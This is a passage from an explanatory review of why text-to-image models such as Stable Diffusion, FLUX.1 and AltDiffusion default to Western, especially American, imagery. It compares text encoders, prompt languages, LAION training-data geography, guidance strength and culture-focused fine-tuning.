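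The researchers also broke down Stable Diffusion's pictures of a king into the English words that contributed most to them. For the Arabic word for "king", these included "poetry" and "Iraq", and for the Russian word, they included "communist" and "Orwell". English speakers might associate these words with a place, but a Russian user who asks for a king is unlikely to want them reflected in the picture.

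### Better understanding can spread the default

Models that handle several languages well often draw nearly the same picture whichever of those languages the prompt is in. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, tested five multilingual models with nine languages and 3,630 prompts. The models' text encoders included AltCLIP, multilingual T5 and the language model Gemma 2. In the paper's example images for "accountant", two of the models mostly drew white men for prompts in English, German, Italian, French and Spanish. These are all European languages, so the examples don't show whether Arabic or Korean prompts gave the same result.

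The prompt's language can still affect more than local faces and settings, including a person's apparent gender. Given the same random noise, the model MultiFusion produced almost identical portraits for the German "Doktor" and the English "doctor", except that the apparent gender changed. Across the full set of prompts, Friedrich and colleagues found that gender bias varied considerably between languages.

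Further training can improve a model's grasp of a language without making its pictures more local. In *PaMuk-Bench*, Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026) translated 10,200 English prompts into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. Most of the prompts were captions from COCO, and the translators had to stay as close as possible to the English. Models generally did worse in the new languages across image generation and four other tasks, even with multilingual pretraining. Fine-tuning on the translated data removed most of the gap.

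But the pictures in that data are COCO photographs and images that older models generated from the English captions. A model trained on them should generate a kitchen more reliably from a Hindi prompt, but the kitchen probably won't look more Indian.

Current systems also perform unequally across languages despite multilingual pretraining. *WeGenBench* (2026) found a persistent difference between Chinese and English in a group of recent models, including Qwen-Image and Z-Image. *On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduced LingT2I, a benchmark with 33,000 prompts in ten languages, and found that performance was unequal and that patterns in the images varied with the language and its cultural context.

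Even so, recent models seem to show weaker script effects and follow the shared default more closely. *Where Culture Fades* reports that current models often produce culturally neutral or English-biased pictures for prompts in other languages, and Lyu and colleagues found that translating a prompt into Chinese had little effect on the values a picture conveyed. The image hypothesis predicts this for a better encoder, but these studies used different models and measures from the older ones, so they can't show that the encoder caused the change.

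Changing the nationality while keeping the language fixed tests whether a model understands the prompt or only reacts to its script. If the Hindi prompts for "a German person" and "a Mexican person" produce a German and a Mexican, the model has used the words. AltDiffusion's positive score in the languages it learned is a gain in understanding. FLUX.1's Chinese-looking people and most of Stable Diffusion 2.1's local pictures are probably reactions to the script, because they depend so little on the prompt's meaning.

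A local picture for a prompt that names no place can still be an improvement, provided the model also follows the prompt when it names a different country. AltDiffusion may come closest to doing both. If the figures from Ventura and colleagues are in the right order, its pictures matched the prompt's language in eight of ten cases when the prompt named no country. Holtermann and colleagues found that it usually followed the culture when the prompt named one. Its generator learned from captions in many languages, including English, so it could have learned what houses look like in pictures captioned by Chinese or Arabic speakers.

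## What changes when only the text encoder is changed?

Replacing CLIP with T5 or an LLM, while keeping the training pictures the same, makes an image model follow complicated prompts more closely. The two main experiments that did this didn't measure culture or geography, so they can't show whether the Western default changed. Other researchers have altered the vectors inside an encoder without changing the image generator. They found that the encoder's output can change which country a picture shows, even when the prompt names no place, but they chose the country themselves.

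### T5-XXL against CLIP in Imagen

Saharia and colleagues trained small image models with different text encoders: CLIP, two sizes of BERT (an earlier Google language model) and five sizes of T5. Enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the image generator did, which helps explain why later developers adopted T5-XXL.

On COCO captions, the model with the T5-XXL encoder and the model with the CLIP encoder scored about the same on two automatic measures, one of image quality and one of how well the image matched the text. The second measure uses CLIP, so it may have favoured the model with the CLIP encoder.

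People saw a difference on harder prompts. The team trained two larger models, one for each encoder, and compared them on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories. Raters saw eight pictures from each model and chose the set that better represented the text, or stated no preference. They preferred T5-XXL in all 11 categories.

Those categories include colours, counting, misspellings and odd combinations ("A panda making latte art"), but none concerns culture or place. The closest is rare words, such as "octothorpe", a name for the # sign. T5's win in that category fits the encoder hypothesis, which predicts the largest gains for uncommon terms. But "octothorpe" is an English word, so the result may not carry over to "lehenga" or "banku".

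### Twelve encoders on the same pictures

In a fuller comparison, Wang and colleagues trained 27 models with 12 text encoders. Every model used the Stable Diffusion 2 design and the same LAION training images. A small trained layer converted each encoder's vectors to a common length, and the rest of the setup stayed the same.

They tested the models on 1,600 prompts from the GenAI-Bench benchmark and had GPT-4o score how well each picture matched its prompt. Repeating the test changed the scores by about 0.004 at most. The table gives the results for six encoders. The CLIP and T5 results use the last layer, and the LLM results use a normalised average of all layers.

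| Text encoder | Parameters | All prompts | Scene | Comparison | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.35 billion | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.522 | 0.480 |
| T5-XXL | 4.7 billion | 0.741 | 0.809 | 0.717 | 0.599 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 billion | 0.740 | 0.823 | 0.704 | 0.589 |
| Gemma2-9B | 9 billion | 0.753 | 0.814 | 0.703 | 0.651 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.769 | 0.837 | 0.716 | 0.630 |
| bge-Gemma2 | 9 billion | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.776 | 0.712 |

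The highest-scoring encoder, bge-Gemma2, is a version of Gemma2 fine-tuned to represent text in many languages. This is weak evidence that multilingual training helps, because the test didn't vary the language of the prompts and the other two encoders with this kind of fine-tuning did worse than the LLMs they came from. The one based on Mistral scored 0.750, and the one based on Qwen2 scored 0.654.

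Part of CLIP's deficit may come from its size, since it is by far the smallest encoder in the study. It also accepts only short prompts. Among the LLMs, larger versions did better than smaller ones. For example, using last-layer vectors, Gemma2 scored 0.640 with 2 billion parameters and 0.710 with 9 billion. The gap between CLIP and T5 therefore doesn't show how much T5 gained from training on text instead of captions.

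GenAI-Bench labels ten skills, none of which is culture or geography. The closest is "Scene", where the gap between CLIP and T5 was the smallest of the ten, at 0.08. That score measures only whether the image matches the prompt, not which country a model depicts when the prompt doesn't specify one.

These models could still be used to test the default without new training. Under the image hypothesis, the American share of brides and grooms should be about the same for every encoder. Under the encoder hypothesis, it should be lower for T5 than for CLIP, and perhaps lower still for bge-Gemma2.

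Wang and colleagues had Gemma2-9B expand each test prompt with extra detail, up to 80 words. Given "a bride and groom", it might add a white gown before the prompt reached the text encoder. A test of the default should therefore use the short prompt, although this would be less like the models' training captions, which were also lengthened by machine. Guidance strength should stay fixed, as it did in the original study, because changing it affected the scores at least as much as some changes of encoder did.

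### Switching off T5 in Stable Diffusion 3

An easier test is to remove T5 from a single model. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, T5-XXL and two CLIP encoders, and each was randomly left out at times during training, so the finished model can run without T5. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, people found the pictures about as attractive without T5 and only slightly less faithful to the prompt, though the loss was larger when the prompt asked for written words. Those ratings did not cover culture either.

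To test whether T5 changes the Western default, a researcher would generate each picture twice from the same random noise, once with T5 and once without. The generator would be identical, so any difference would come from T5's vectors. As an invented example, suppose 90 of 100 wedding pictures look American without T5. A drop to 89 with T5 would mean it has almost no effect on the default, while a drop to 60 would give considerable support to the encoder hypothesis.

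The same switch could test cultural fidelity, with prompts such as "a lehenga". It could also show whether CLIP alone makes images from Chinese prompts look Chinese in Stable Diffusion 3, as it probably does in FLUX.1.

Stable Diffusion 3 without T5 is not equivalent to a model that never had T5, because its generator was trained with both T5 and CLIP. Comparing its images with and without T5 would show what T5 adds to CLIP, but not what happens when a multilingual LLM replaces CLIP.

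### One foreign letter in an English prompt

In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) give direct evidence that an encoder can change which country a picture seems to show. They replaced single Latin letters in prompts with look-alikes from other scripts, such as the Greek omicron for "o". A reader would hardly notice the change, but a computer stores the two letters as different characters.

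With DALL-E 2, the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" produced cities in various styles. When the first letter was replaced with a Greek capital alpha, all four pictures showed Greek architecture, and two looked like Athens. Replacing it with the Scandinavian letter Å produced waterfront cities like Bergen.

Ventura and colleagues later showed similar examples with pictures of a king, but Struppek and colleagues also measured the effect. They used 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects, and had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate ten pictures for each, with and without a foreign letter. They then used a separate CLIP model to compare each picture with a text naming the expected culture:

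Relative bias = average of [sim(with letter) − sim(without letter)] / sim(without letter)

The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, while the Korean and African letters strongly affected people. The Cyrillic letter had a weaker effect overall.

Two further experiments suggest that the text encoder is the source. In the first, the researchers took the difference between CLIP's vectors for a Latin and a non-Latin character and added it to the vectors of an English prompt. The images then looked Korean or Arab, although the prompt contained no non-Latin characters.

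The second was an association test on the vectors alone. For Greek, each word w gets the score

s(w) = mean cos(w, Latin letters) − mean cos(w, Greek letters)

and the size of the effect is

d = [mean s(Western words) − mean s(Greek words)] / standard deviation of s over all the words

A positive d means that words associated with Greece lie closer to Greek letters than Western words do. The researchers ran the test on the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on M-CLIP, a multilingual imitation of CLIP.

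| Script | Effect size d, CLIP | Effect size d, M-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five effects are statistically significant for CLIP, but none is significant for M-CLIP. Struppek and colleagues suggest that multilingual training might prevent the problem, but they didn't generate pictures with M-CLIP. Kandinsky 2.1 uses M-CLIP, and its low surface-over-semantics score gives some reason to doubt their suggestion. Whole sentences may carry traces of a language that a test of single letters misses, or the image generator may contribute to the problem.

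Struppek and colleagues also repaired the fault by changing only the encoder. They trained a copy of CLIP's text encoder for 500 steps to treat a prompt containing one of five foreign letters as if it were all Latin, producing the vector that the original encoder gives for the all-Latin version. They also trained the copy to keep the original vectors for ordinary prompts.

With the new encoder, the foreign letters had almost no effect. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, rose only slightly, from 17.05 before the repair to 17.22 after it.

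Since nothing else changed, the encoder must have caused the Greek or Korean look. This counts against the strict image hypothesis, that the generator alone determines the country when the prompt doesn't name one. The generator had learned to draw many places, and a small shift in the vectors was enough to select one.

But the repair removed the local look and brought back whatever the ordinary English prompt produces, which is the opposite of the change that would support the encoder hypothesis. And when a user types "a city" in plain English, the prompt contains no foreign letter for T5 or an LLM to respond to.

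### Prompts with and without a cultural label

*Where Culture Fades* searches multilingual encoders for the vectors that make a picture look Chinese or Italian. It introduces CultureBench, a set of 7,932 web pictures from 15 language or region groups. Each picture has two captions in the local language. One names the culture, as in "a Japanese-style stone rabbit figurine", and the other is meant to describe the same thing without naming the culture.

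Two AI models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify each generated picture as one of the 15 groups or "unrecognisable". The score is the percentage of pictures they assign to the expected group. Random guessing would give about 6%.

| Model | Text encoder | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | 9.36 | Not reported |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP, T5-XXL | 14.83 | Not reported |
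| PEA-Diffusion | Multilingual, connected by an adapter | 21.65 | 35.62 |
| AltDiffusion | AltCLIP, built on XLM-R | 23.05 | 44.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL | 25.13 | Not reported |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored highest without the label, but T5 probably isn't the reason. FLUX.1 also uses T5 and scored much lower, and T5 can't represent Chinese or Arabic characters. A model can also score well just by reacting to the script, as in Ventura and colleagues' test with translated prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also scored much lower than AltDiffusion (−1.01 against −0.11) on ImageReward, an automatic estimate of which pictures people would prefer. That would be consistent with pictures that look local but don't show the requested object.

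Its lead also disappeared on 100 captions from outside the benchmark, where it scored 17, the same as FLUX.1. AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion each scored 15, and SDXL scored 10.

The label roughly doubled AltDiffusion's score and raised PEA-Diffusion's by about two-thirds. Some of that gain may come from other differences between the captions. In the examples in the supplement to *Where Culture Fades*, the labelled Italian caption asks for spiral pasta, while the unlabelled one asks for noodles. The labelled Ukrainian caption names a bandura, a traditional string instrument, while the unlabelled one mentions only a zither. A model that can draw a bandura could produce more Ukrainian pictures from the labelled caption even if the label itself had no effect.

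### Finding the units that carry the label

The researchers then searched the text encoders for the parts that respond to the label:

1. They measured how much attention passed between the label and the noun in each layer, and subtracted the corresponding value for the unlabelled prompt. The difference peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion.
2. They fed the attention values from that layer into a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites them as a longer list of units, only a few of which are active at once.
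3. They scored each unit by multiplying how often it was active by how strong its activity was. For each culture they kept the few highest-scoring units, and dropped any that also responded strongly to unlabelled prompts.
4. They masked those units and generated the pictures for the labelled prompts again.

The first step is odd, because an unlabelled prompt contains no label from which attention could pass. The masking test is more informative:

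| Model | No masking | Selected units masked | Same number of random units masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEA-Diffusion | 35.62 | 7.65 | 33.04 |
| AltDiffusion | 44.54 | 12.04 | 42.45 |

PEA-Diffusion's score fell almost to the level of guessing, so the selected units seem to carry much of the information from the label to the generator.

The random units are a weak control, though. In a sparse autoencoder, most units are inactive for any given prompt, so masking a few at random should do little. Masking other units that are just as active would be a fairer comparison. A damaged picture would also lower the score, because the judges could no longer assign it to the right group. The paper reports no measure of image quality for the masked versions.

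### Two remedies inside the encoder

If masking these units removes the cultural look, amplifying them might restore it when the prompt has no label. The first remedy, which needs no training, multiplies the activity of the selected units by 1 + λ. In PEA-Diffusion, the score rose as λ increased to 7, then fell at 8.

The second adds a small trainable module to the same layer and freezes everything else. Training adjusts the module to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between each generated picture and the CultureBench picture for that caption.

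| Model | No label | Random units amplified | Selected units amplified | Trained module | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEA-Diffusion | 21.65 | 21.04 | 33.91 | 36.63 | 35.62 |
| AltDiffusion | 23.05 | 20.38 | 30.06 | 32.66 | 44.39 |

Amplification closed 88% of the gap between unlabelled and labelled prompts for PEA-Diffusion, but only 33% for AltDiffusion. Fifty experts in cultural studies also rated the pictures for cultural relevance, and the new method scored 77.6, compared with 60.4 for the next best system.

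Amplification works much like adding the label to the prompt. Each culture has its own units, so the researchers have to choose which to amplify. They do this by linking each language to one region. In another experiment, they used the English prompt "a tall building" and produced different national styles by amplifying different units. The models did not get better at choosing a country on their own.

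The link between language and region could also cause new mistakes. If someone asks in Spanish for a Thai dress, amplification might make the dress look Spanish. CultureBench can't test this because none of its prompts name a culture other than the one linked to their language. Holtermann and colleagues' surface-over-semantics score would be a useful check for this.

### Is the knowledge present but inactive?

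*Where Culture Fades* argues that the models already have the cultural knowledge but that unlabelled prompts don't activate it strongly enough. The researchers present this as a hypothesis with several kinds of support and don't claim to have proved what individual units cause.

The first half of the claim is partly right. The label and the amplified units both produce recognisable national features without changing the generator, so it must have learned those features already.

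Even with the label, however, the judges assigned fewer than half of the pictures to the right group, which suggests that much is still missing. The judges do well with real photographs. They picked the one photograph out of four that matched a cultural element 91.57% of the time, close to the 94.18% of human experts. That task is easier than choosing among 16 labels for a generated picture, so the judges may account for some of the failures. The rest must come from an encoder that loses part of the prompt or a generator that can't draw what the prompt describes.

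The score also measures whether a picture is recognisable, not whether it is correct. A building with upturned eaves and red lanterns can count as Chinese even if no Chinese builder would have built it that way. Stereotypes may even raise the score because they are easy to recognise. As λ increases, the pictures move towards the most typical features of the target culture.

"Not activated" also describes the default more than it explains it. In the notation of the first section, it means that P(k | prompt) is low for Japan when the prompt is "a metal box", although the model can draw a Japanese-looking box when asked. The image hypothesis predicts the same thing if few training pictures with such captions look Japanese. The experiments don't show whether the low share comes from the encoder or from the training pictures.

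The evidence from the trained module isn't conclusive, because the module learns from CultureBench pictures. This training can change which look the encoder associates with each language, though it can't expand what the frozen generator is able to draw. On the 100 outside captions, the module raised PEA-Diffusion's score by 20 points and AltDiffusion's by 17, while amplification raised them by 7 and 5. Much of the module's larger gain may therefore be newly learned.

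Both models also use multilingual encoders that developers fitted to generators built for CLIP. The researchers say that anyone using a different text encoder must repeat the search for layers and units. T5-XXL and LLMs may not concentrate cultural information in one layer. Wang and colleagues got their best results from LLMs by averaging every layer, which suggests that useful information is spread through the network. If so, changing a single layer might do much less.

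## How much of the default comes from the training images?

Most of the default probably comes from the training images, though nobody has measured the share. Researchers who altered the vectors inside an encoder could only bring out looks that the image generator had already learned from pictures. The rough origins of those pictures are known for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but not for most newer models, because their developers publish little about their training data.

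### Where LAION's pictures come from

LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, lists 5.85 billion web images with their captions. About 2.32 billion captions are in English, 2.26 billion are in more than 100 other languages, and the remaining 1.27 billion have no clear language. Stable Diffusion's developers trained its early versions mainly on the English part, leaving out about 60% of the collection.

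*Where Do Images Come From?* estimates the geography of the English part from its captions. The researchers took up to a million captions for each of 20 everyday things, such as houses, kitchens and flags. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the place names and assigned each caption to a country, using a place-name database. Another model discarded pictures that didn't show the thing. The researchers also labelled 5,000 captions themselves, and about nine in ten of the countries Gemini assigned to these were right.

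They did the same for DataComp1B and CC12M, two other collections with English captions. Across all three, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that name a place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated much more strongly with the size of its economy (0.82) than with its population (0.26 in LAION). In LAION, almost half of all countries had less than two-thirds of the share of houses that their real number of houses would suggest.

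In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) counted country names and adjectives in an earlier LAION collection and got a different order of countries. China came first with 1.78 million images, ahead of France, the United States and India. This method misses captions like "a house in Brooklyn" but counts "French doors" as France, so it probably understates the American share. Among images that show people, the United States came first with 603,457, just ahead of India with 601,939. If India is equally prominent in Stable Diffusion's training data, that could help explain its high ratings in Basu and colleagues' survey of default pictures.

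Pictures of a country may also show an outsider's view of it. Rege and colleagues cite an estimate that tourists took about 47% of the photos of underrepresented countries in YFCC100M, a collection from the photo site Flickr.

### Captions that name no place

The default depends mainly on captions that name no place, and a method based on place names can't identify where those pictures were taken. Such captions make up 55.1% of the captions in the English part of LAION. The share is 83.0% for kitchens, 66.8% for cars, 37.1% for houses and 16.8% for hotels.

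If people leave out the expected country, as in the earlier wedding example, the 48% understates how much these three countries contribute to the default. But many pictures without a place name may be product photographs that could come from almost anywhere. *Where Do Images Come From?* doesn't try to infer where these pictures are from by their content, because nobody has a reliable record of web images' origins to check the results against.

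Captions in other languages name a different mix of places. South America accounts for 26.4% of the Spanish captions that name a place, and Japan is the most common country in Japanese captions. A developer who keeps only English captions therefore also chooses which countries the generator learns to draw.

### Do generated pictures follow the data?

Girrbach and colleagues used software to find and label 200 million people in LAION-400M. It labelled about 28% of them as white, roughly four times as many as it labelled as Black, the next largest group. More than half got no racial label because the image gave too little evidence. The software agreed with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other.

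The topics of the pictures also differed by ethnicity. Those most strongly associated with white people included ageing, pregnancy and flowers, while those associated with South Asian people included cricket, Bollywood and Indian religions. A caption about pregnancy that mentions no culture is therefore more likely to accompany a picture of a white woman.

To test whether models reproduce such patterns, the researchers compared the share of women in LAION pictures for words such as "sailor" and "homeowner" with the share in up to 100 Stable Diffusion pictures for each word. A straight line fitted to the results accounted for 64% of the variation between words in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4.

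This evidence is about gender, not country. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The comparison also can't separate the generator's effect from the text encoder's, because Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder was trained on OpenAI's own collection of web images, which probably had similar imbalances.

The training images don't fully determine the output either. *Where Do Images Come From?* compares Stable Diffusion 1.3's pictures of named countries with LAION pictures that have short captions. The LAION pictures were 2.7 times as varied, partly because the generated ones were often close-ups. The generated pictures looked fairly realistic but covered very little of the range of the real ones. For example, the generated cars in India were old and dilapidated, although the training pictures show many kinds of car.

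### How guidance can sharpen a majority

Guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on the predicted noise ε, may cause some of this narrowing. If c is the prompt, ∅ an empty prompt and w the strength of guidance, the adjusted prediction is

ε̂ = w × ε(x, c) + (1 − w) × ε(x, ∅)

With w above 1, this roughly corresponds to choosing images with a probability proportional to

p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w)

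Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the images captioned "wedding" look American, compared with 60% of all images, and that w = 3. The weights are then

- American-looking: 0.8³ × 0.6⁻² ≈ 1.42
- Other: 0.2³ × 0.4⁻² = 0.05

The American share becomes 1.42 / (1.42 + 0.05), or about 97%.

Guidance exaggerates whatever is more common with the prompt than without it, so it doesn't always favour the majority. If 90% of all images looked American, the same calculation would reduce the American share of weddings from 80% to about 44%.

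This calculation simplifies real sampling. It ignores differences between pictures within each group, and the generator combines predictions at many noise levels, which doesn't produce exactly this distribution. But guidance works the same way with CLIP, T5 or an LLM, so changing the encoder doesn't remove the effect.

Girrbach and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion similarly exaggerates gender imbalances in its training data. But many words that appear mostly with women in LAION still produced mostly images of men, so exaggeration can't fully explain the bias.

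### CLIP's influence without a CLIP text encoder

CLIP can affect even a generator that doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, because developers also use CLIP to choose training images and score results.

LAION kept an English image-caption pair only if CLIP scored their similarity at 0.28 or higher. If CLIP hasn't learned the word "lehenga", a correctly captioned photograph of one may score too low and be excluded. A photograph of a white wedding dress captioned "bride" is more likely to pass. Imagen used T5 to encode its prompts, but nearly half of its training pairs came from LAION, so CLIP had helped select those pairs.

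CLIP filtering probably affects the mix of countries less than the English-speaking web itself does. Google assembled CC12M without CLIP, yet 12 of the 15 most common countries are the same in CC12M, LAION and DataComp1B. The top 15 countries account for 70.8% of captions that mention a place in CC12M and 77.2% in LAION. The filter could still reduce coverage of rare garments and dishes more, which a study of houses and kitchens wouldn't detect.

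Developers also choose training images for their looks. LAION trained a small model to predict, from CLIP's image vectors, how much people would like the look of a picture, and Stable Diffusion's developers used its scores to choose images for later stages of training. If the people who supplied the ratings liked tidy, well-lit interiors, the generator would be trained on more pictures of those and fewer of ordinary homes.

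CLIP can also influence a generator during final tuning. PickScore and HPSv2, two widely used preference scores, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated pictures. Seedream 2.0 encodes its prompts with an LLM, but its developers built the models that score its pictures from a bilingual CLIP. Tuning a generator to raise such a score can teach it CLIP's biases along with the preferences of the people who made the choices.

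It is hard to know how much any of this affects newer models. The documentation for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium lists a billion images for the main training, 30 million chosen for their looks and 3 million for preference tuning, but gives no breakdown by country. Black Forest Labs has not described the training images of FLUX.1. The large suburban houses that FLUX.1 draws for Nigeria could come from the original training images, the way images were selected or the later tuning.

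### What an English-only filter removes

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the language filter directly by training SigLIP models on different versions of the same web collection. SigLIP is a close relative of CLIP that recognises pictures but doesn't generate them. Some models learned only from image-caption pairs in English, others from pairs in all languages, and others from those same pairs with every caption translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion pairs, and the researchers repeated each version three times.

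The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from homes at different income levels. Native speakers of five languages chose the concepts and pictures in MaRVL.

| Test | English pairs only | All languages | All languages, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
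| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet (mostly Western pictures) | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the caption for a COCO picture | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The models trained on translated captions did best on all three culturally broader tests, although they had never processed any Hindi or Chinese. The gain therefore came from the additional pictures and the content of their captions rather than from learning more languages. The landmark names in the test were in English, which helps explain why these models beat the multilingual ones. Still, the result suggests that a generator with an English T5 encoder could benefit from training on a wider range of pictures with translated captions.

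The English-only models sometimes mistook a foreign landmark for a similar one in an English-speaking country. One, for example, identified the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower. They also recognised fewer objects from poorer homes, with 29.9% recognised for the lowest income group on Dollar Street and 62.4% for the highest. Training on global data with translated captions reduced that gap from 32.5 percentage points to 27.4.

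The English filter looks like an improvement if judged only by ImageNet and COCO. The findings also held when Pouget and colleagues used an image-text similarity filter like LAION's to remove about 60% of the pairs. But their filter was trained on global data, so it may have handled non-Western pictures better than LAION's did.

The researchers conclude that later training on global data can't fully repair a model that started with English pairs, but their landmark results are more encouraging. Using global pairs for the last sixth of training raised landmark accuracy from 43.8% to 46.2%. Using them for the last third raised it to 49.2%, about as high as global training throughout, but lowered the ImageNet score by about two points.

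These experiments all test recognition. A model that can't tell an Iranian tower from a Canadian one would probably also draw the Iranian tower badly, but nobody has repeated the experiment with an image generator. The tests also use the name or picture of a particular thing, so they are more relevant to cultural fidelity than to the default.

### Changing the pictures and keeping the encoder

For generators, the best evidence comes from a much smaller experiment. In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures that people had chosen to represent their own culture. They adjusted only the image generator, leaving the CLIP text encoder unchanged.

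The CCUB dataset has 924 captioned pictures from China, India, Korea, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States, with 134 to 189 from each. For every country except the United States, at least five recruits who had lived there for five years or more chose pictures from Google searches or their own photographs. The pictures cover categories such as food, clothing, festivals and tools, with both traditional and modern examples.

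A model trained on so few pictures can easily learn to copy them. Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the model's predictions for a picture's detailed caption close to those for plainer, machine-written captions. They also compared the content of generated images with that of CCUB photographs, instead of only comparing noise predictions.

The last addition uses the original model's mistakes. Untuned Stable Diffusion generates a picture with the same layout as a CCUB photograph, from a plain caption that names the country. Training then minimises

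max(d(x, x⁺) − λ d(x, x⁻) + m, 0)

where x is the new model's picture, x⁺ the CCUB photograph and x⁻ the untuned model's picture. The function d measures how different two pictures are in content, λ sets the weight of the bad example, and m is a margin. The new model's picture has to become more like the photograph and less like what Stable Diffusion would have drawn.

Fifty-one people from the five countries each ranked only pictures of their own culture, made by four versions of the model. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

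| Version | Represents the culture | Avoids stereotypes | Avoids offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| CCUB, with the copying penalty | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Content comparison added | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Bad examples added | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

Pictures of named cultures can therefore improve a good deal without a new encoder, but new photographs account for only part of the improvement. Adding the bad examples required no more photographs, and it improved the rank for cultural representation by 0.51, as much as the first round of training on CCUB did. The ranks are relative, so even the best version may be far from accurate. In direct comparisons, raters found the first CCUB version less offensive than Stable Diffusion 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

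The experiment provides little evidence about the Western default. Liu and colleagues focused on prompts that name a culture and left prompts that don't for later work. They show examples for "a photo of a person" that look more varied than Stable Diffusion's, but don't measure the difference. They also trained a separate version for each country. A model tuned on Nigerian pictures might well generate more images of Nigerians by default, which would replace one default with another.

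The survey also shows the risk of tuning a model to raise its CLIP score. The average score was highest for untuned Stable Diffusion (0.813), which people liked least, and lowest for the version they liked best (0.799). Yet SCoFT used CLIP's image encoder to compare content. CLIP seems to have been useful for comparing a generated picture with a real local photograph, but not for measuring how well the picture matched a text about the culture.

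An earlier project, Japanese Stable Diffusion (2022), had two training stages. Its developers first trained a Japanese text encoder with the image generator frozen, then trained both on pictures with Japanese captions. They expected the first stage to make Japanese prompts work and the second to make the pictures look more Japanese. That expectation fits the image hypothesis, but they didn't publish measurements for each stage.

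### Models trained on Chinese and English data

Hunyuan-DiT, Kolors, Seedream 2.0 and Qwen-Image are a natural comparison with Stable Diffusion because Chinese companies trained them on both Chinese and English captions. However, both their text encoders and their training images differ from Stable Diffusion's.

The technical reports for Kolors, Seedream 2.0 and Qwen-Image don't give the countries their training images come from. Kolors was trained on billions of image-caption pairs, some from LAION and DataComp, so it shares some sources with Western models. Seedream 2.0's developers searched for additional images of Chinese subjects to correct existing models' weak understanding of Chinese culture. The Qwen-Image report divides its data by subject into about 55% nature (including objects and food), 27% design, 13% people and 5% synthetic images.

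The companies' own tests mostly measure quality. In Tencent's evaluation, 59.0% of Hunyuan-DiT's pictures passed on every criterion, compared with 56.7% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 71.0% for DALL-E 3. Experts recruited by Kuaishou gave Kolors an average satisfaction score of 3.59 out of 5, against 3.58 for Midjourney 6 and 3.26 for Stable Diffusion 3. These scores cover qualities such as attractiveness and how well a picture matches the prompt, so a model could do well on them whether it drew Chinese or American people by default.

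*Exposing Blindspots* is the main independent evidence on the default, but it covers only one of these four models, Qwen-Image. When English prompts didn't name a country, the audited models, including Qwen-Image, produced pictures that resembled their pictures of the United States. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of Hunyuan-DiT, Kolors or Seedream 2.0.

Some users say that Kolors and Qwen-Image tend to draw East Asian faces when the prompt gives no ethnicity. These reports are anecdotal and seldom include picture counts or the language of the prompt. But they don't necessarily conflict with the audit, which compared each model's default pictures with its pictures of the United States. If a model drew East Asian people in both, the two sets would still look alike. People were also only one of the audit's eight categories, which included buildings and food. The separate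 skin tone test can't distinguish East Asian from European faces, since light skin is common in both regions.

The language of the captions may explain why Chinese training data doesn't remove the American default. Spanish and Japanese captions in LAION tend to come with pictures from places where people speak those languages, and the same is probably true of Chinese. In a bilingual collection, the English word "kitchen" would then still appear mostly with pictures of kitchens from the English-speaking web, however many Chinese kitchens the collection contains. The link between the word and those pictures would weaken if developers wrote new captions in both languages for every picture.

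Prompting for a kitchen in English and in Chinese, without naming a country, would test this explanation. If it is right, the Chinese prompts should produce more Chinese kitchens than the English ones. People from both countries could judge the images.

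## Does a language model that rewrites the prompt help?

Rewriting helps when a prompt names an unfamiliar object and the language model describes it. But the rewriters in commercial systems also add clichés about whatever country the user names. There is no good evidence that they make the default less American.

A language model can encode a prompt, but it can also rewrite one, so that the text encoder receives the new wording instead of the original. Some systems use language models for both jobs. When Lyu and colleagues tested FLUX.2 with its rewriter, for example, one Mistral model expanded the prompt and another encoded it.

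### What a rewriter can add

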